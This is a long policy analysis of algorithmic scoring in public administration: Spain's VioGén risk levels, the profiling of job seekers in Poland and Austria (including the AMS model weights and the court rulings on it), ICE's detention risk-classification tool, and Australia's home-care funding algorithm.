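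Removing the lowest level, negligible risk, seems to have changed how cases are labelled more than how women are protected. In November 2024, about 85% of women with active cases were classified as facing little risk. In March 2026, the low level alone accounted for 85% of cases. Under the old rules, the police had up to 90 days to reassess a woman at negligible risk. They now have up to 90 days to reassess a woman at low risk if no court measures are in force.

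Women registered in VioGén are still being killed. A woman killed in Alhaurín el Grande in January 2026 had been rated at low risk, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026) reports that seven of the 16 women killed in 2026 up to April were in VioGén (44%), compared with 15 of 58 in 2023 (26%). One of the seven, Tulia, had been rated at medium risk a week before her death and had a restraining order against her former husband. She had declined a police escort, and he killed her an hour before their court hearing.

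These numbers are too small to show that VioGén 2 is worse than its predecessor. The share of victims known to the system can also rise because the system covers more women. El Periódico's *Violencia digital o agresiones a embarazadas* (2026) reports that the police now open 25–30% of new cases without a complaint from the victim.

According to the same article, the ministry plans a larger revision of the questionnaire in 2026. It intends to drop indicators that no longer predict violence and add others, including attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. López-Ossorio, who works on VioGén at the ministry, calls attempted strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence in cases that already involve physical violence. Escarraman's husband had choked her before VioGén rated her risk as negligible.

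Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, criticises the algorithm's design as "not very transparent" in La Voz de Galicia's *El Ministerio de Igualdad propone revisar el sistema de valoración de riesgo* (2026). But the prosecutor who coordinates work on violence against women calls VioGén 2 a "good" tool in Bolaños (2026), *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*. The same article reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded or were never set up. The police score may be the only formal estimate of risk a judge has when a second assessment can't be done in time.

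## Profiling of job seekers in Poland and Austria

Employment services rarely have enough training places, wage subsidies and counselling time for everyone registered as unemployed. Poland and Austria both tried to divide this help by scoring clients and sorting them into three groups with different support for each, much as Spain's police attach protection measures to a risk level. Poland calculated the score from a questionnaire, and Austria used a regression model. Such groups can change an agency's norms as well as its individual decisions, because they determine who is considered worth an expensive course and which exceptions a counsellor has to justify.

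### Poland: a profile that limited what clients could ask for

Poland's labour ministry introduced its profiling system in May 2014. According to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*, the system divided unemployed people by their "readiness" to work, where they lived, any disability and other data.

Some of these data came from a computer-based interview described by HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The questions sounded open, but the program accepted only preset answers. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 answers, and a difficulty not on it could not affect the score. The score determined the client's profile, which determined the kinds of help the client could apply for. Profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

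*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the rules excluded about a third of unemployed people, those classed as lacking "employment potential", from most labour market programmes. Nobody could appeal against a profile. Even if a clerk thought that one of these programmes would help such a client, the client was ineligible while the profile stood. A legal rule made the score binding, and clerks could choose only among the options the rule left open.

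Supporters presented the tool as a remedy for unfair treatment by job centres, including "creaming", the practice of giving better-qualified people preferential access to programmes. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how supporters promised uniform assessments across the country and more "rational" spending. But a rule that keeps people without "employment potential" out of most programmes also favours those who are easier to place. Because this preference now came from a national rule instead of a clerk's habits, it was easier to identify and challenge, but it also applied in every job centre.

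Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska treat the tool as a record of which client attitudes the state considered "desirable" and which it saw as "demanding adjustment". On this reading, a client's claim to help depended on having the right attitude as well as on skills or need.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and for rules set in generally applicable law instead of internal regulations. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal took a similar view on the second point in 2018, ruling that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify the data the system collected. Poland stopped using the system in 2019.

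A new statute could have met the Tribunal's objection without giving clerks or clients more say over a profile, and could also have left many choices to the system's developers. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces the discrepancies and "backstage decision-making" involved in building the Polish algorithm.

### Austria: three groups from two predictions

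Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) began developing its profiling model in 2016 and started a pilot in late 2018. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes a set of regression models. The short-term models estimate a client's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term models estimate the chance of getting at least 180 days within two years.

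Staff training slides by Marte-Huainigg (2020), in *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, show how AMS combined these estimates with rules of its own.

| Group | Cut-off | AMS rules that take precedence | Planned support |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | At least 66% on the short-term estimate | Includes adults with a job offer | Less spending on programmes |
| Middle | Everyone else | Includes all under-18s, and people aged 18 to 24 whom the model rates low | Most of the resources |
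| Low | Under 25% on the long-term estimate | Excludes people under 25 | A counselling and support service, or another suitable offer |

The rules for young people reflect Austria's training obligation for under-18s and training guarantee for under-25s. For policy reasons, AMS also planned to keep funding certain people whatever their score, especially those with recognised disabilities and those aged 50 or over.

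### One applicant's score

Holl and colleagues published the weights for one of 96 models. It makes the short-term estimate at the start of a case for people with a complete four-year employment record. The models differ in the period they predict, the kind of record a client has and how long the client has been registered.

The calculation starts at 0.10. This is the value for an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, works in services and lives in the most favourable type of local labour market. He has no health impairment, worked for at least three quarters of the past four years and had no earlier spell of registered unemployment in that time. The main adjustments are:

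| Characteristic | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Second-least favourable type of local labour market | −0.83 |
| Employed for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
| Earlier unemployment in one of those years | +0.65 |
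| Earlier unemployment in three or four of those years | +1.98 |
| An earlier spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |

It may seem odd that earlier unemployment raises the estimate. One possible reason is that seasonal workers register often and soon return to work.

If *s* is the total, the estimated chance of finding enough work is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*))

Consider a 40-year-old Austrian woman with a ten-year-old child, a completed apprenticeship and a background in services. She lives in the most favourable type of area and has no health impairment. She worked for most of the past four years, apart from one short spell of unemployment during which she joined no AMS programme. Her total is

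0.10 − 0.14 − 0.15 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.61

This gives a chance of 64.8%, just below the cut-off for the high group. In the next table, one fact about her changes at a time.

| Applicant | Total | Estimated chance | High group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.61 | 65% | No |
| Without care duties | 0.76 | 68% | Yes |
| A man, with or without care duties | 0.90 | 71% | Yes |
| Aged 50 or over | 0.04 | 51% | No |
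| In the second-least favourable type of area | −0.22 | 45% | No |

The woman would almost certainly join the middle group, because someone with a 65% chance of three months' work within seven months is unlikely to have less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. The deductions for her sex and care duties could therefore bring her more support, since AMS planned to spend the most on the middle group. If the long-term model contained similar deductions, they could reduce support for a woman near the 25% cut-off by moving her into the low group.

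AMS counted care duties only for women. Its president said the data showed that these duties had minimal impact on men's job prospects. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, an analysis of the system's documents, reports this explanation and the public anger over the published weights. The weight for living in a difficult area is almost three times the combined weights for sex and care duties, although applicants can control neither the local economy nor their sex.

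AMS (2019) put the model's accuracy at about 80% or 85%, depending on which outcome it predicted. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* cites accuracy of 81–86% for the low group, varying by province, which means that 14–19% of the people in that group found enough work despite the prediction.

### Why the middle group?

AMS had practical reasons for changing how it spent its budget. Marte-Huainigg's slides show the long-term jobless rising from 20% of unemployed people in 2013 to about 33% in 2019, with little improvement even when the economy was doing well. According to the slides, support programmes had also become less effective. AMS argued from experience that expensive programmes did little for the job prospects of the high and low groups, because clients with high scores would mostly find work anyway and those with low scores needed a different kind of help first.

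The AMS model estimates a client's chance of finding work, not how much a course would raise that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course would raise the long-term chance from 20% to 30% for a client in the low group and from 50% to 55% for a client in the middle group. The client in the low group would gain twice as much. To justify concentrating money on the middle group, AMS needed separate evidence about what its programmes achieved for each group.

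Even with that evidence, somebody has to decide what the budget is for. An agency that wants the most people in work per euro will fund the clients a course helps most, while one that puts the worst-off first may fund someone with a smaller expected gain. The strongest reason to call the Austrian grouping a political choice expressed as a prediction is that even an accurate model doesn't determine which of these aims to pursue.

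AMS also chose the periods of seven months and two years used to define the predicted outcomes, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of an explanation. The reasons for the cut-offs were unclear. Holl and colleagues describe a statistical method that balances correct predictions of success against correct predictions of failure. AMS later told the country's equality ombud that it had set the cut-offs so that errors would tend to fall in the middle group, where clients would not lose support because of a mistake.

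*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* also warns of a feedback loop. If people in the low group receive less help and therefore find less work, later models trained on their outcomes will predict worse prospects for similar people. The size of this effect would depend on how much the lost help would have improved their chances of finding work. AMS's claim that expensive courses did little for this group implies a small effect, but the model's accuracy cannot confirm that claim.

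AMS answered the charge of discrimination by saying that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market and did not cause it. Recording discrimination in a model is not the same as endorsing it, but the effect on clients depends on how the agency uses the result. According to Marte-Huainigg's slides, most women were in the middle group, and women received an extra 3.5 percentage points of the budget. However, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that a policy of equal funding for men and women had recently ended. Changes to such rules could alter how the system treated women even if the model's weights stayed the same.

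PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. This restriction was much milder than Poland's, although the number of measures available gives little indication of how much money would reach the group.

### What counsellors could change, and what counted

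According to the ministry leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019), the counsellor always made "the decision about the actual grouping". The training slides set out two exceptions. Counsellors could not depart from AMS's own rules, such as those for young people and clients with job offers. They also did not have the final decision if a "perspectives check", a further review for clients at risk of a low rating, reached a different result from theirs.

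In other cases, counsellors could enter their own grouping in a separate field and give reasons. They had information about motivation, addiction, debt and housing, which the model ignored. The model also did not distinguish a school-leaving certificate that qualifies someone for university from a university degree. AMS argued that the model combined with a counsellor's corrections "certainly" gave the best results. But AMS's accuracy figures describe the model alone, and corrections can make predictions worse, as they mostly did when the bail judges overrode an algorithm.

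The agency's performance targets gave counsellors a reason to care about the computer's grouping even when they disagreed with it. According to Marte-Huainigg's slides, the targets for 2020 used only the computer's groups. AMS would measure the effectiveness of training only for the middle group, and would exclude the low group when measuring the success of its support programmes and the length of cases. It had suspended a separate target for the share of low-group clients receiving support, because the new service for them was still being set up.

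Counsellors have the authority to move a client from the low group to the middle group and arrange a course. If the client then found a job, however, the success would not count towards the office's training results under these targets, because the computer would still place the client in the low group. An office under pressure to meet its targets would do better to give the course place to someone the computer had rated as middle.

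This design prevents an office from improving its results by moving difficult clients into the low group, as it could if counsellors' own groupings counted. Because the targets leave that group out, an office also does not look worse for taking on people who need a long time to find work. The targets probably shift attention towards easier clients, but the slides describe only plans, and AMS's records do not confirm that counsellors responded this way.

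Caseworkers in Denmark seem to have kept more room for discussion. Software used in Danish job placement predicts the risk of long-term unemployment and suggests programmes. Goldsmith and Yang cite work by Flügge and colleagues (2021) as evidence that caseworkers there still exercise discretion together, by consulting one another and talking to clients.

### The Austrian litigation

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system as of 1 January 2021, the day AMS had planned to make it compulsory for counsellors. The authority found no adequate legal basis for the profiling. It also objected that the guidelines giving counsellors the final decision were only internal, and that some counsellors might rely on the score alone.

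The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that counsellors made the final decision, and declined to consider whether they might routinely accept the computer's result.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned this judgment in December 2023 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It accepted that employment law gave AMS a sufficient basis for using personal data, including health data, to assess job prospects. But EU law separately restricts solely automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice had just ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision.

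On that basis, the Austrian court held that the AMS score would be an automated decision if it was decisive in assigning a client to a group and the assignment significantly affected the client, even if the counsellor formally had the last word. Training and instructions might show that counsellors considered other factors, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors counsellors used or how much weight they carried, so it had to hear the case again.

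On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found that counsellors' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Counsellors always interviewed the client first, and they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computer's result when their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. AMS also tracked how often counsellors changed results, so that managers could step in if a counsellor accepted every result without review.

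The court decided that AMS's rules and safeguards gave counsellors real freedom, and it saw no sign that they would still treat the score as decisive. These safeguards go further than a bare right to override the score, but they do not show how counsellors would have behaved once the tool was compulsory and their offices had targets to meet.

PPC Land's account of the ruling says that counsellors received detailed explanations of each classification, but this safeguard also looks weaker in the training slides. According to the slides, the accompanying text listed a client's most striking characteristics, which were not the cause of the classification, and about 30% of clients had no such text. AMS planned to revise these texts before the summer of 2020, so the court may have considered a better version. Counsellors could also ask a colleague in their regional office to check a doubtful result.

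The court allowed no ordinary appeal, but the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound also describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but AMS no longer has the tool. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said after the ruling that AMS would not revive the project and that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression.

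VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban forced AMS to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million. This probably included the pilot's records of how often counsellors changed a client's group, which would have been the most direct evidence of how they used their discretion.

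## US immigration detention: changing the software to change the policy

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people the government wants to deport, changed its policy less openly than the Polish and Austrian employment services, which wrote down what each group of clients could receive. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed its risk-assessment software's ability to recommend release. Officers kept the same legal power to release people but used it about half as often.

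### How ICE decides whom to detain

The law requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests, such as those with a final deportation order or certain convictions. It may release others, with or without a bond, while an immigration court considers their case. To be released, they must convince an officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings. ICE makes this decision within 48 hours of the arrest. An immigration judge can review the decision, but sometimes only weeks or months later.

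ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide since January 2013. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how it works. The program scores people using points that ICE sets and can change. An officer interviews the person, and the program adds information from criminal and immigration databases. The officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child, and then checks whether the law requires detention. The program totals the points for criminal history and rates the person's danger to the public as low, medium or high. It rates the risk of flight in the same way, originally using facts such as length of residence, family ties and a stable address.

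The tool converts each pair of ratings into a recommendation, as in the grids that American courts use for bail. The officer either agrees or gives a reason for disagreeing, and a supervisor then makes the final decision. An officer who wants to release someone against the tool's advice therefore has to persuade a supervisor.

The tool began with four possible recommendations and lost two of them.

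| Period | Release | Detain, with the option of bond | Leave it to a supervisor | Detain without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to February 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| February 2015 to June 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| From June 2017 | No | No | Yes, but less often | Yes |

### The change of 5 June 2017

In 2018, Reuters revealed that ICE had removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. According to Above the Law (2018), a legal news site that relayed the story, an ICE spokesman confirmed the change and pointed out that staff could still override the tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) tested how much this ability to override mattered. The new version also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

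Hausman used regression discontinuity in time, which resembles Albright's comparison of Kentucky defendants who scored 13 and 14, but with a date instead of a score as the cut-off. People whom ICE assessed shortly before 5 June should be much like those it assessed shortly after. If the release rate follows a steady trend up to that date and then suddenly drops, the size of the drop measures the effect of whatever changed that day. A gradual influence, such as a new administration's tougher approach, would change the trend without causing a sudden drop.

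The release rate, including release on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. This is surprising because those officers were now disagreeing with the tool about some people whom the old version would have recommended for release, so the case for release should have been stronger on average.

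The method cannot separate the effect of the software from that of any other instruction that took effect on the same day. The new version also changed the flight-risk scores, and Hausman could not separate their effect from that of the recommendations. The Kentucky study avoided this problem because the scoring there stayed the same. Hausman also had no demographic data and so could not compare effects by race or nationality.

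Above the Law blamed the new software for a tripling of detentions in 2017. The software alone cannot have caused this, because ICE was already detaining about 90% of the people it assessed. Koulish and Evans report a tripling only for people with no criminal history, and most of that increase must have come from ICE arresting more of them.

### Advice that officers followed in one direction

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Hausman contrasts this with criminal courts, where judges in one bail study overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. In Stevenson and Doleac's research, judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert offenders from prison and 27% of recommendations against it. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials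 almost never rejected advice to detain, and suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the pattern.

Because of this asymmetry, ICE could reduce releases by changing the recommendation. Let *r* be the share of all cases that a new version moves from "release" to "detain". Let *f* be the share of release recommendations that officials used to follow, and *o* the share of detention recommendations that they override. If officials treat the moved cases like any other recommendation to detain, the release rate falls by

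*r*(*f* − *o*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool recommended release in 10% of cases before that option was removed, and officials followed 40% of those recommendations. Suppose also that officials override 1% of recommendations to detain, both before and after the change. Removing the release option then lowers the release rate by 3.9 percentage points. The adherence rate rises from about 93% to 99%, although nobody has become better at judging risk. If officials had already been ignoring nearly all release recommendations, removing them would have changed almost nothing.

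### How officers' decisions changed the tool

The Obama administration introduced the tool partly to steer officers towards less detention, and expected them to resist. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They compared how often officers disagreed in writing with the tool's low and high danger ratings.

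| Version | Disagreement in low-danger cases | Disagreement in high-danger cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (2012–13) | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3 (2015–16) | 20.3% | 1.7% |

Disagreement became less common but more one-sided. Koulish and Calvo interpret this imbalance as a "punitive bias". A low danger rating did not always lead to a recommendation to release, since the person could still be a flight risk, so some officers who disagreed in these cases may have wanted a more lenient outcome. Hausman's figures separate release recommendations from detention recommendations, and they make it unlikely that this explains much of the imbalance.

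Officers' rate of disagreement also varied while the software stayed the same. Under version 6.3, the overall rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 presidential election approached. On 26 September the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Officers disagreed in 26% of low-danger cases over a 44-day period, but in 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the next day. There were only about 115 such cases a day, so some of this jump could be chance, and the effect was barely significant in Koulish and Calvo's fuller model.

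ICE judged its risk-scoring tool partly by how often staff overrode it, which gave the tool's designers a reason to make it recommend what supervisors were already doing. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules through information requests and a lawsuit, and found that ICE had changed the points for some offences and the cut-offs between risk levels to reduce overrides. As a result, people with records that had once counted as low danger now counted as medium. ICE had also told supervisors during the national launch that they could override the tool based on existing local policy, so local habits could shape the rules for the whole country through overrides.

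Adjusting the tool to match past decisions brings its recommendations closer to what officials would have done anyway, but it can also make later decisions harsher. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people and supervisors detain 60 of them. The agency treats the 60 overrides as errors in the tool and changes the recommendation to detention for the whole group. The 40 people whom supervisors would have released now face a recommendation that officials almost never reject. The resulting low override rate makes the stricter version look accurate, so the agency sees little reason to correct it.

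Political leaders also prompted revisions. In November 2014 President Obama announced that enforcement would focus on "felons, not families" and on recent arrivals. The February 2015 version of the tool made the date of entry the main measure of flight risk, raised some minor offences, such as drug possession, from low to medium severity, and removed the bond recommendation. According to Koulish and Evans, the tool stopped being a useful measure of risk at this point, more than two years before it stopped recommending release.

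### Did the software cause the policy or record it?

New York's records help answer this because they show the tool's advice and the final decisions year by year. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) analyses 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office as evidence for a lawsuit against the agency. The table below covers only people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight. The two 2017 rows come from subtracting the declaration's yearly figures from its totals before and after the change.

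| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | ICE released them or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 37% | 56% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 65% |
| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 24% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 42% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 95% | 21% |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0% | 4% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0% | 3% |
| 2019 (to 30 September) | 70 | 0% | 4% |

In the first five months of 2017 the tool recommended release for nearly everyone in this group, and officials rejected at least three quarters of those recommendations. Officials were therefore already largely following the new policy before the software changed. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors' override rate in low-danger cases rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. They argue that these overrides helped bring about the June version. Both may instead have resulted from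 Secretary of Homeland Security John Kelly's instruction to officers in February to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's criminal history or risk.

The software still seems to have affected ICE's decisions. After 5 June the share of low-risk people whom ICE released or offered bond fell from 21% to 4%. The numbers are small (32 of 155 people, then 4 of 89), but the national data show a sudden drop on the same date.

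After the change, the New York tool recommended detention in only 14% of these low-risk cases and left the other 86% to a supervisor. ICE detained at least 266 of the 278 people whose cases were left to supervisors, so deference to the tool's advice cannot explain most of the detentions. One plausible explanation is that officials no longer had to justify detention. Until 5 June, they had to enter a written reason for detaining someone whom the tool recommended for release, but the new version no longer recommended release. Supervisors may also have taken the new version as a signal of what headquarters wanted.

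New York's figures therefore suggest that the software both recorded a policy that many officials were already following and removed an obstacle to applying it to almost everyone. Hausman's national result is stronger evidence that the change had an effect of its own, but it cannot show whether officials were deferring to the program or to the managers who had changed it.

An even more visible change followed the removal of the bond recommendation in 2015. Until 13 February 2015, the tool had recommended bond in 21% of New York cases. ICE set bond in 559 cases in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The office detained 60% of all people without bond in 2014 and 92% in 2015. Part of this increase may reflect a change in whom ICE arrested, because the number of cases fell by half and fewer people were detained, but this explains the near-total disappearance of bond less convincingly.

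The 2013 figures also show that New York's officials rejected the tool's advice to detain in at least 29 cases. The tool recommended release for 56 low-risk people that year, but ICE released or offered bond to 85. In 2018, by contrast, the office released only 45 of the 3,288 people it assessed, counting all levels of risk.

### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE over what they called its "No-Release Policy". The Intercept (2020) reported that the New York office had departed from the tool's advice less than 1% of the time since 2017. For most low-risk people the tool made no recommendation that officials could reject, so this figure does not by itself show that they were rubber-stamping its decisions.

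ICE denied that such a policy existed. It said that supervisors made every final decision after considering the individual case, and pointed out that the tool was leaving more decisions to them. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), answered that this did not explain why detention had risen so steeply. ICE also noted that 2,108 of the 2,477 people the office arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had a conviction or a pending criminal charge. The judge replied that ICE had not claimed this share changed suddenly around 2017.

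Hellerstein concluded that the agency could not credibly dispute what "its own data strongly shows". The court was thus willing to infer a general policy from a pattern of decisions, even though there was no written order and officials formally had discretion. Whether ICE could have adopted such a policy through public rulemaking is a separate legal question.

The judge barred the office from applying stricter practices than those it used before 6 June 2017. This standard was weak because the office was already detaining 94% of people without bond in 2016. The judge cited higher release rates, but these were averages that included the more lenient years before 2015.

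ICE appealed but withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The parties settled in March 2022. The settlement, described in The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, requires officers to consider release in every case it covers, take account of vulnerabilities such as disability, and consider what a person can afford when setting bond. Officers must also document their assessments and undergo training.

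Releases did not recover. Newsday reports that between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) summarises the plaintiffs' claim that the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. Joe Biden was president for nearly all of this time, so the practice outlasted the administration that had removed "release" from the software, and had apparently become the office's normal way of working.

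On 7 August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. The judge ordered the agency to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and extended court monitoring by a day for each day that ICE failed to comply. "What compliance looks like isn't clear," Anne Venhuizen, one of those lawyers, told City Limits. The settlement requires officers to consider release but does not require any particular number of releases, so an office could complete every form and still detain almost everyone.

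### The tool under the detention rules of 2025 and 2026

ICE was already detaining people without using the tool before the second Trump administration. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, which found that ICE had not assessed 33% of the people it detained. Nine of its 25 field offices had completed less than three quarters of the required assessments. When ICE did use the tool, staff followed nearly all its recommendations to detain. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 (3.5%) of the 339,478 people the tool recommended detaining, according to the inspector general's figures in The Blaze's *ICE released over 11,000 'high flight risk' illegal aliens*.

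The New York court had objected that ICE released too few people, while the inspector general was concerned that it might release dangerous ones. ICE promised to issue formal guidance by November 2024 on using the tool and justifying decisions. If the guidance makes officers write more whenever they depart from advice to detain, the few overrides that remain will become harder to make.

Legal changes in 2025 left fewer detention decisions that the risk score could affect. The tool, as Koulish and Evans describe it, recommends detention for anyone the law requires ICE to detain, however low the person's risk, so the score makes no difference for people ICE places in that category. In January, the Laken Riley Act extended mandatory detention to certain people charged with theft and other offences. In September, the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, ruled that immigration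 judges could not grant bond to people who had entered the country without inspection, though many federal judges rejected that reading of the law.

ICE may still use risk ratings to decide where to hold people. In a court-approved agreement in *Hernandez v. McElroy* (S.D.N.Y. 2026), the government said that decisions about where to detain people often involve bed space and "detainee risk classification". The agreement does not name the tool, so the phrase may not refer to the Risk Classification Assessment. It is also unclear whether ICE still runs that assessment after most arrests, or whether any version since 2017 can recommend release.

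## Home-care funding in Australia: an algorithm that assessors may not overrule

ICE changed what its software could recommend but formally left officers the power to override it. In Australia, the health department removed that power for the staff who assess older people for government-funded help at home. Since 1 November 2025, they have had to accept the funding level that the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) produces, even when they think it is wrong.

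The Support at Home scheme pays for services such as nursing, personal care and cleaning so that people can stay out of residential care. It has eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Moving up or down one level changes a person's budget by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

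### How answers become a funding level

An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the IAT, a digital form that includes 11 clinical tests to use as needed. An algorithm then works through three layers, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The first is a score from 0 to 48 for how independently the person functions. The second is a score from 0 to 36 for how well the person's needs are already met. The third concerns "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar scores.

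The Aged Care Rules 2025, made under the Aged Care Act 2024, set out fixed bands for the first two scores. For the third layer, the Rules list six groups of answers:

- cognition, medical conditions and medication
- social circumstances
- bladder and bowel problems
- the carer's situation
- psychological health
- physical health and frailty

Regression equations that are not in the Rules determine whether these factors are "significant". The tool is therefore rule-based in its first two layers and statistical in its third. The aged care news site HelloCare (2025) reports that the department calls the whole process rule-based and says it is not artificial intelligence.

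The table condenses the bands from the Rules as first published (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). "Basic" means the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, which provides simpler help outside the eight levels.

| Functional independence | Needs met | Level without significant compounding factors | Level with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | Basic | Basic |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | Basic | Basic |
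| 35–41 | 0–30 | Basic | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

In every row after the second, significant compounding factors move a person up one level. The equations outside the Rules therefore determine which of two adjacent levels most applicants receive.

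A small difference in the first score can matter more. Someone who scores 25 for independence and 28 for needs met, with no significant compounding factors, gets level 3. If the independence score were 24, the same person would get level 6. Each step between levels is worth at least A$5,300 a year, so the single point is worth at least A$15,900 a year. Any cut-off separates some people who are nearly alike, but this one makes the budget depend heavily on how an assessor scores one borderline answer.

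The second score may also surprise families. If help from a spouse or daughter counts as meeting a need, two equally frail people can receive different levels because relatives help one of them. Strain on a carer can count as a compounding factor, but adds at most one level.

### The queue for funding

People wait for the money after they are assigned a level, so a second algorithm sorts them by priority. This algorithm is a simple points score that uses no statistical model.

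| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs urgent access to ongoing home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Has waited more than six months and lives in a remote or small rural area | 1 |

Five or more points make a case "urgent", four make it "high", two or three "medium", and fewer than two "standard". An urgent need on its own gives a person enough points for medium priority.

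A man with a fast-moving neurological disease might think clearly, live with his wife in a city, and be neither Indigenous nor at risk of losing his home. He would have two points even if the assessor recorded an urgent need. Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026) reports that by 30 June 2026, everyone in the urgent category received funding within a month, while people in the medium category waited five to six months. The Rules also offer a short-term end-of-life pathway, but only to people who are expected to live three months or less and whose ability to function has already fallen sharply.

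Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family facing a wait of ten to eleven months for a mother with a progressive neurological disease and extensive needs. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the points system can easily produce such a result.

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, amended the classification and priority rules in January 2026 through the *Aged Care Legislation Amendment (2026 Measures No. 1) Rules 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), so some of these figures may have changed. The August 2026 version of the *Aged Care Rules 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) still contains both sections.

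### From pilot to instruction

In 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended replacing several assessment processes with a single one. In response, the department developed the IAT and piloted it for three months from April 2023, mainly to collect data for designing the classification. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments during the pilot.

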